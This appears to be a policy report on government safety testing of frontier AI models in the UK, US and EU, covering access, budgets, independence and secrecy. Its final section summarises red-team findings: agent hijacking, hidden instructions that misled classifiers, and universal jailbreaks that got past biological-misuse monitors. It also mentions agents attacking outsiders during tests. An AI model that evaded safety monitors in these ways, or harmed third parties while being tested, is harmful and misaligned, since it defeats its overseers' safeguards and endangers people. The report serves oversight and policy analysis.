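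| Access | Whatever the developer grants, often with safeguards reduced | Under confidentiality terms, with the details unpublished | Through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and release plans |
| Who sees the results | The institute and the developer, and the public if the institute publishes | Security agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The European Commission | The NSA, which sends recommendations to the developer |
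| If a developer refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | Fines and possible limits on sale | A breach of the law, with release generally at stake |

### Testing by agreement

UK AISI still depends on developers' consent for access to their models. The terms can be generous, as when OpenAI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers for the institute, but the time for testing can be short, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested over four days.

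A developer faces no legal penalty for refusing a test. When Anthropic suspended some external cyber evaluations after the incidents of summer 2026, it also kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing, as eWeek reported. The incidents gave the company a respectable reason to refuse, but the UK institute could not have compelled it to take part even if it had no such reason.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the British government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, UK AISI still had no statutory power to demand a model. It has no founding statute either, so ministers can rename it, move it to another department or change its priorities without asking Parliament, and they have already done all three.

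The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, after renegotiating the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

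Specialists from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge of weapons or attack methods that they would never share with a company.

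By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. This is a substantial record for a voluntary system, although the number seems to include tests done after release. NIST does not say how many models it asked for and did not get, so the evaluations could cover nearly all the important models or only those that developers were happy to submit.

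An agreement between a developer and a government also gives the public no right to the results. CAISSI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, but in August members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped releasing reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could now alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. A developer that has shared a model in confidence is unlikely to object if a bad result stays private.

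In September 2026 six companies signed a different kind of voluntary promise, a one-page White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

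These commitments do not give CAISSI any access, and the companies will choose their own auditors. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with announced testing agreements in May. Microsoft was one of the five but did not sign the accord.

### The executive order's invitation

On 2 June 2026, executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opened a second route for the US government to review AI models. It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. One department is the Treasury, and the other two act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps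 defend civilian networks.

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, which houses CAISSI, is only consulted on the design of the system, and the director does not have to consult it about particular models. A month earlier, NIST had announced that CAISSI would be the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

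Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the developer can give the government access from 1 September, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets. They can then choose together which banks and power companies should get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

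The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. Many reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. In this example, counting back from public release would move the start from 1 September to 2 October, a day after the banks got the model. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

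An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a release. He also said the framework was meant for models with a step change in cyber capability, not for "incremental version numbers". But version numbers are a poor guide to capability. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a small update to GPT-6 Astra, yet it was much faster on Zero Energy.

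The order expressly rules out using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order alone to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

The system counts its 30 days back from a release, so it is rather poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A company could keep such a model in-house for months without reaching a release date. CAISSI's agreements are more flexible in this respect, since they have already led to tests of unreleased models.

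### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but still withheld. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's full text under the Freedom of Information Act in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It then sued and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November.

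Keeping the threshold secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn which skills the US government fears most. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, especially now that three companies have read a draft and can plan their releases around rules that smaller competitors have not seen. A left-right coalition has called for the procedure to be published, and Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

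Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI. The framework does not seem to ban such sharing completely, since OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra three months after the White House had finished the framework. It could still limit when developers may share models or which ones they may share.

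The NSA's director also helps to set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside able to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The government would still make the final decision. An additional assessor would use up some of the 30 days, but it would at least let someone with no stake in the original threshold check how the agencies apply it.

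There is some evidence that companies use the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra and said that participation was not mandatory, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

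### How voluntary is it?

Events in June help explain Altman's "of course". About ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply, days after unveiling them. On 26 June the government allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable.

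That same day, OpenAI announced that it would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first. It did so at the government's request but objected to making such a process permanent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

None of this followed the order's procedure, which the agencies had not yet finished designing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action against Anthropic relied on export control law and that a report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered it. There was no formal test or agreed threshold. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity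 industry believed the action had a factual basis.

The legal publication Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system through the order. Such a system would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress, and Just Security expected the courts to stop any attempt without one. This is probably right about a general permit system. But the administration had a statute it could use for a particular model, or at least one it was prepared to use. Courts also work slowly compared with the AI market, and a company whose newest product is offline has a strong reason to settle.

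So a developer that declines a review breaks no law, but it has to consider how officials might use their other powers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. That goes a little too far, because there is no public case of the government punishing a company for refusing to take part. But every developer now knows from the June episode that the government can keep a model off the market for weeks without testing it.

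### The EU's power to demand a model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

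The AI Office can first request documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. If the office finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

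A developer that refuses access or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros.

The AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but it usually gets involved later. UK AISI sometimes gets access to a model weeks before the public does. The AI Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model, so the AI Office may begin its evaluation when millions of people are already using it. This delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

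By the start of December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months. It has to request information, give reasons and hear the developer before the Commission can impose a fine, so a lack of fines in that period would not be a sign of leniency. Many developers also follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, which gives the office less reason to demand their models. The power to demand models may have an effect without being used, since a company that can be forced to hand over a model has less to gain by refusing a voluntary request. The size of this effect will be hard to judge until a developer challenges the power.

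### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act comes closest to compulsory government testing in the United States. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

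The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer could then generally release the model only if it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency couldn't block a model by failing to finish its review.

Unlike the AI Act, the bill is therefore a licensing law in practice. It could also face a constitutional challenge, because US courts have sometimes treated code as speech and are suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. Such a law is more likely to survive if it has clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The bill has deadlines, but a classified threshold like the one in the executive order would make the criteria hard to challenge.

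Even under this bill, CAISSI would not get a legal right to test models. Its parent, the Commerce Department, would write the rules, but the NSA would get the models. As of mid-November, the bill was with the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

A separate bill would establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026 but left the centre's budget for later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's article mentions no requirement for developers to submit models. The main benefit would be that a future administration could not abolish the centre without Congress's agreement.

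The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, instead covers risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. Its sponsors' main difficulty is how far to limit state rules. The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in these areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed, and members were still redrafting on 1 December.

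The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after something has gone wrong. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from being offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in one of OpenAI's tests, because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

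The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory testing worry most about developers that would not volunteer. Companies that expect a reassuring result have good reason to invite testers, but those that suspect their model is dangerous, or are racing a competitor to release, have reason to refuse, delay or submit an earlier version. Voluntary testing could therefore work well on average and still miss the dangerous models that governments want it to catch.

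The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that voluntary testing already works. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024, other leading developers joined in May 2026, and companies could agree to share any model with substantially new capabilities a few weeks before release. None of this needs a new law. The record partly supports the institute, since the best-known American developers do take part, but it covers a period when cooperation was popular and demanded little of developers. Anthropic's suspension of external cyber tests shows that even one of the more willing developers can quickly withdraw access.

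Gottheimer also argues for government testing because private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is convincing for the small part of testing that depends on secrets, but much of the evidence on cyber capabilities, including Irregular's, has come from private testers without access to secrets.

The cost of delay depends on how long a review lasts and what else happens in the meantime. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon at the frontier grows by a factor of

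2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34

in two months. A model that spent the American AI Security Act's full 60 days in review would therefore come out into a market whose best models could handle cyber tasks about a third longer than before. Sixty days is also between a quarter and a half of the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models to be behind. If a US law slowed only American developers, it would use up part of the time that defenders have to prepare.

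Defenders of compulsory reviews can answer that they need not add much time. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and a company can use a 30-day review to finish its documentation and safeguards. This argument holds if the review finds no problems, but if the NSA recommends changes on the thirtieth day, making them will delay the release further. In Federal News Network's report, former CISA official Doc McConnell raises a related concern that the existing framework's classified tests and nondisclosure rules will keep new models from the security staff who could use them for defence.

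Perhaps the most practical objection to a legal duty is that developers might cooperate less. A good test needs more than access, and testers benefit when a developer switches off its classifiers, explains which tools suit the model and shares its own results, as OpenAI did with METR. A law can require some of this, but it has to describe it in advance, and testing methods change every few months. A company that regards the tester as an opponent may let its lawyers decide what to send. But a government can keep its agreements alongside a legal duty. Financial supervisors have long had the power to demand records from banks, and they still do most of their work through conversations.

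The two sides disagree most sharply about political misuse. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory "choke point" would become a tool for whichever administration inherits it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, likewise fears that officials could use the voluntary order against companies for political reasons. Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from the June episode, in which the government blocked a model from a company it was already in conflict with, and it was hard to tell whether safety was the motive. It argues that the United States already has licensing in its worst form, and that a statute with fixed criteria would leave officials less room for favouritism.

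Transformer is right that the lack of a testing law did not protect Anthropic. But a law could make the same decision easier to take and harder to challenge if the threshold stays secret, the same agency sets and applies it, and judges defer to claims about national security. A new licensing law might also leave in place the export control powers that the government used in June.

People usually argue about "mandatory testing" as a whole, but much of the disagreement is about the power to block a release. A government could require developers to provide access before release but let them decide whether to release the model. That would deal with refusals and late access, and it would give officials much less power to misuse. But officials would have no remedy if a test went badly and the developer released the model anyway. The EU comes close to this, except that its access often comes later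 and the Commission can restrict a model afterwards. In Congress, the American AI Security Act combines access and blocking in one procedure, so a member who supports required access also has to accept the power to block.

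## Do the institutes have enough money, staff and independence?

CAISI currently has trouble paying people who can build a realistic target and ensuring that they are free to report what they find. It would need to do both to test models well, even if Congress required developers to hand them over.

### What does a serious test cost?

Computing time for testing is cheap. UK AISI's long attempts at narrow tasks, which use up to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each, so running all 95 tasks ten times would cost about $9,500. Twelve runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run. Testing every new checkpoint or renting servers for a large open-weight model would cost more, but labour is probably the greater expense.

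The Zero Energy range took five months to build. If a range took ten engineers (an invented number) the same time, and each engineer cost $250,000 a year, including office and equipment, it would cost about $1 million to build, before any models were tested on it.

Someone also has to read the records of the test runs. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of agents, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they missed any serious mistake it made along the way. Finding such mistakes requires checking every step the agent took, and a hacking run can have hundreds of steps.

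Classified work costs even more because it needs secure rooms, approved computers and staff with security clearances. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, CAISSI employs only US citizens, so it cannot hire the many foreign AI researchers who live in the United States.

The remaining candidates can easily earn more at a company. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made this point at a House hearing in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. These may suit researchers who would never join the civil service for life, but they work less well for building cyber ranges, because an engineer who leaves after a year takes away a lot of knowledge about the network.

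### How much do the institutes have?

Congress gave the American centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The centre therefore received about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

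Published comparisons with Britain differ mostly in whether they count the loan. The AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI if the US centre has $10 million without the loan. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as the US centre, which implies almost $90 million if the centre has $15 million with the loan. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff, which would give it nearly twice as much money per employee to spend on outside range builders, computing or better salaries.

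Smaller institutes have budgets closer to the American institute's. In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or roughly US$7 million a year. Australia's government announced A$29.9 million for its own in 2025. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission, but its safety unit is only one of several, and the others do work such as supporting research and advising on the law.

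At the invented cost of $250,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Cyber is only one of the centre's six teams, which also include agent security, chemistry and biology, and industry partnerships. The AI Action Plan alone gave the centre 17 tasks. At the end of September 2026, NIST listed all six teams as not hiring. It gave no reason, but three years of flat funding would be enough to explain it.

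The difference between the two institutes seems to show in their results. Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but credit the American centre with none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies write those documents and the centre may have reported findings in confidence. The centre had found serious flaws before, including those in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

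Both parties in Congress seem willing to pay more. The House bill that would establish the centre in law now provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios that the centre really needed closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources. Obernolte had proposed the higher figure in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources gave a different reason: a House rule stopped the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

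A second $10 million could pay for a few ranges, but not for continuous testing of every important model in several fields. More money also does not guarantee good tests. UK AISI has far more, yet its security staff took three days to notice that agents in one of its tests were acting against outsiders.

### Who runs the American centre?

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, became head of the centre, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed that he had left but did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

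Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall too (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). Elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, so it remains uncertain whether Fall was forced out.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting director of the centre since Fall left. The centre reports directly to the NIST director, so Raman is currently his own supervisor. The AP reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent head.

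It also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments in June. But the centre released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and six days later it published joint work with UK AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Both exceptions to the June order concerned foreign competitors. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on NIST's main page for the centre, so the centre appears to have published no assessment of a new model since July. In the same period UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the most capable American models.

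Members of both parties have complained. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to complain that recent assessments of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under the Action Plan. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the centre had lost two leaders, why officials had blocked its reports and why information about its testing agreements had disappeared. In May the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

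Other members asked who was in charge of policy on advanced models. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to these models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They addressed the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to six officials: three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

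### Does closeness to the White House help?

The reports about the centre's new reporting line rely on unnamed sources. Two former officials told the AP about the centre's informal reporting to a White House office, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information, which quoted a White House official on a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

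According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would be around the time the White House removed Burns. The two accounts support each other on the main point, and one source was a current White House official with no obvious reason to invent it. They do not establish whether the move has happened.

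The administration said it needed to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making because coordination with the Commerce Department was poor. This explanation has some substance. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. The centre might have had more influence if one of its testers had been present for the decision. Supporters of the move also expect it to bring more money, and Kratsios has at least publicly endorsed a larger budget.

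Critics fear political interference with the findings. There is no public case of the White House changing a test result, but it has already removed a director, and the administration has blocked reports. Anyone trying to interfere with the findings would need the power to do these things.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute's distance from the head of government is not the main problem. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer regards such connections as one reason for the institute's influence, and they have not stopped it from publishing awkward results, including an account of its own failed test. But its independence is also a matter of custom. A minister who wants an AI company to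 build a data centre in Britain has a reason to prefer a gentle report, and no statute would prevent the minister from asking for one.

A law that protected the director from dismissal without cause and let the centre publish on its own authority would do more for its independence than moving it to another part of government. The House bill would establish the centre permanently, which Transformer expects would give it some protection from political influence. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments responsible for diplomacy or defence. The argument for moving it out of the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is that the department's mission is to promote economic growth, which can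 conflict with finding fault with American products.

### How much should stay secret?

The centre has good reasons to keep some results secret. A full account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers, especially if nobody has fixed the flaw. Developers also share unreleased models on the understanding that the centre will protect their trade secrets. Finally, executive order 14409 requires the NSA to set a classified threshold for cyber capability, and detailed scores from the centre could help outsiders guess that threshold.

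These reasons are better grounds for withholding parts of a report than for withholding all of it. UK AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, cost and test conditions without explaining how to carry out an attack. The American centre did much the same when it helped to assess Kimi K3. It also leads the unclassified evaluations under its mandate, so it has a weaker case for secrecy than the NSA.

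In his letter, Budd supported the NSA's role, praising its expertise and asking that it and the centre work together, but he still wanted the centre to publish its findings "to the extent possible". His main argument was that publication is useful. The centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and outside researchers can build on published findings.

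Secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes. Outsiders could see how strongly GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on METR's treatment of cheating only because METR published all three versions of the result. An official who received just one version in a private briefing couldn't tell that the others existed. Congress has a similar problem when it considers raising the centre's budget to $20 million or $100 million, because it can't see most of the results of the work it would fund.

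Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that the administration increasingly presents model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy. He worries that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force fits that description because its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has no visible role in the force.

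### How much do institutes depend on developers?

Developers control access to their closed models and usually supply the computing for tests, since these models normally run on the developers' servers. A company can make it impossible to test a model thoroughly in four days, without refusing any request, by allowing only a few copies to run at once.

Institutes depend on the companies whose models they test for expertise. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, previously led a model alignment team at OpenAI, and Burns came from Anthropic. This is hard to avoid, because few people outside the developers have worked with the most capable models. Former insiders may also know best where a company's tests are weak. But testers may be too lenient with former colleagues or a possible future employer.

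General civil service rules cover part of this. US law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a tester with shares in a developer would have to sell them, step aside or get a waiver. British civil servants need permission before they take certain outside jobs. Such rules can deal with shares and job offers, but not with friendships or the hope of a future offer. "Tours of duty" would make staff more likely to have that hope, since everyone who joins on those terms expects to leave.

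Burns's removal shows a different risk. If the reports about the reason are right, his link to a developer counted against him because the administration disliked that developer. A conflict-of-interest rule would apply equally to people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When a government excludes people from only one company, experts learn that they can lose a government job within four days because of where they have worked.

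OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the AP. The request may well be sincere, since OpenAI has submitted models for years. The company also has an interest in a well-funded voluntary tester if the alternative is a regulator. The centre can accept OpenAI's support without becoming less independent, as long as the money comes from Congress.

### Can private evaluators fill the gap?

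In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators could see more than an institute does in a short test before release, including models the company never releases. They can also pay higher salaries than a government can. Two outside evaluators, METR and Irregular, have already produced some of the best evidence on cyber capabilities.

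But a developer can limit what its evaluators see or do without them, as the AP points out. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves and hire their own outside testers. The table compares several answers that American politicians have proposed with the developers' own promises.

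| Proposal | Government's part | Private evaluators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' promises | Tests models by agreement | Work inside the companies that invite them |
| Budd's letter, June 2026 | The NSA and CAISSI work together, and CAISSI publishes what it can | Test models and build on CAISSI's published work |
| Draft Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | CAISSI licenses and oversees auditors | Audit developers' models under licence |
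| Cantwell's framework, 7 October 2026 | NIST writes standards, and government experts test continuously | Test continuously and audit developers before release |
| Letter from Cantwell and Rounds, 13 October 2026 | CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories test for serious national security risks | Add testing capacity, if qualified |

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios that CAISSI needs a budget and technical expertise that keep pace with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They treat private testing as an addition to government testing, not a replacement.

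Cantwell's own framework deals most directly with access. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors whatever access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Licensing would keep out incompetent firms, but auditors would still be tempted to please the developers, who could replace them the next year. A government could reduce that temptation by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting a fee from developers and paying the auditors itself.

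Opponents of relying on private evaluators also object that these evaluators lack security clearances. This seems a smaller obstacle than the developers' control over access. The US government already clears many contractors and could clear a few evaluation firms too, although that takes time and would again exclude most foreign staff.

Private firms can therefore do much of the work, but a government that relies on them still needs its own engineers to assess that work. If an auditor reports that a model never got through a hardened network, the model may be weak, or the auditor may just have set too small a token budget. CAISSI could find out which by repeating a sample of the runs with a larger budget, if it had a comparable cyber range and people to operate it.

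## What happens after a test?

Outside the EU, an institute that finds something alarming cannot order anyone to act on it. It can only tell the developer, other parts of government or the public. There is good evidence that these warnings have led developers to fix their products, but much weaker evidence that they affect developers' decisions to release a model.

### Repairs

In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US government credited its own centre (CAISI) and UK AISI with work that led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their security. It did not give details, but the companies had published their own accounts on 12 September 2025. The table combines those accounts, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*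 (2025).

| Kind of weakness | System | Who found it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that became dangerous in combination with agent hijacking | ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Fixed them within one business day |
| Settings that let harmful material get past the filters | OpenAI's products | UK AISI | Changed the settings |
| Monitors that universal jailbreaks could get past | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | Strengthened the monitors |
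| Classifiers that hidden instructions could mislead | Claude | US and UK testers | Patched them |
| Classifiers that missed disguised requests | Claude | US and UK testers | Improved detection |
| A basic weakness that one universal jailbreak exposed | Claude | US and UK testers | Redesigned the safeguards |

The ChatGPT Agent case is the clearest example of a test leading to a fix. The centre found the flaws in a product that people were already using and reported them at once, and OpenAI fixed them by the next working day. No other cause for the fix seems likely.

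UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. Starting in May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. They met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and the work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one.

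How much the repairs improved safety is less certain. Neither company published before-and-after measurements. The testers also had help that criminals lack, since AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find. It had also run more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, which might have found some of the same problems.

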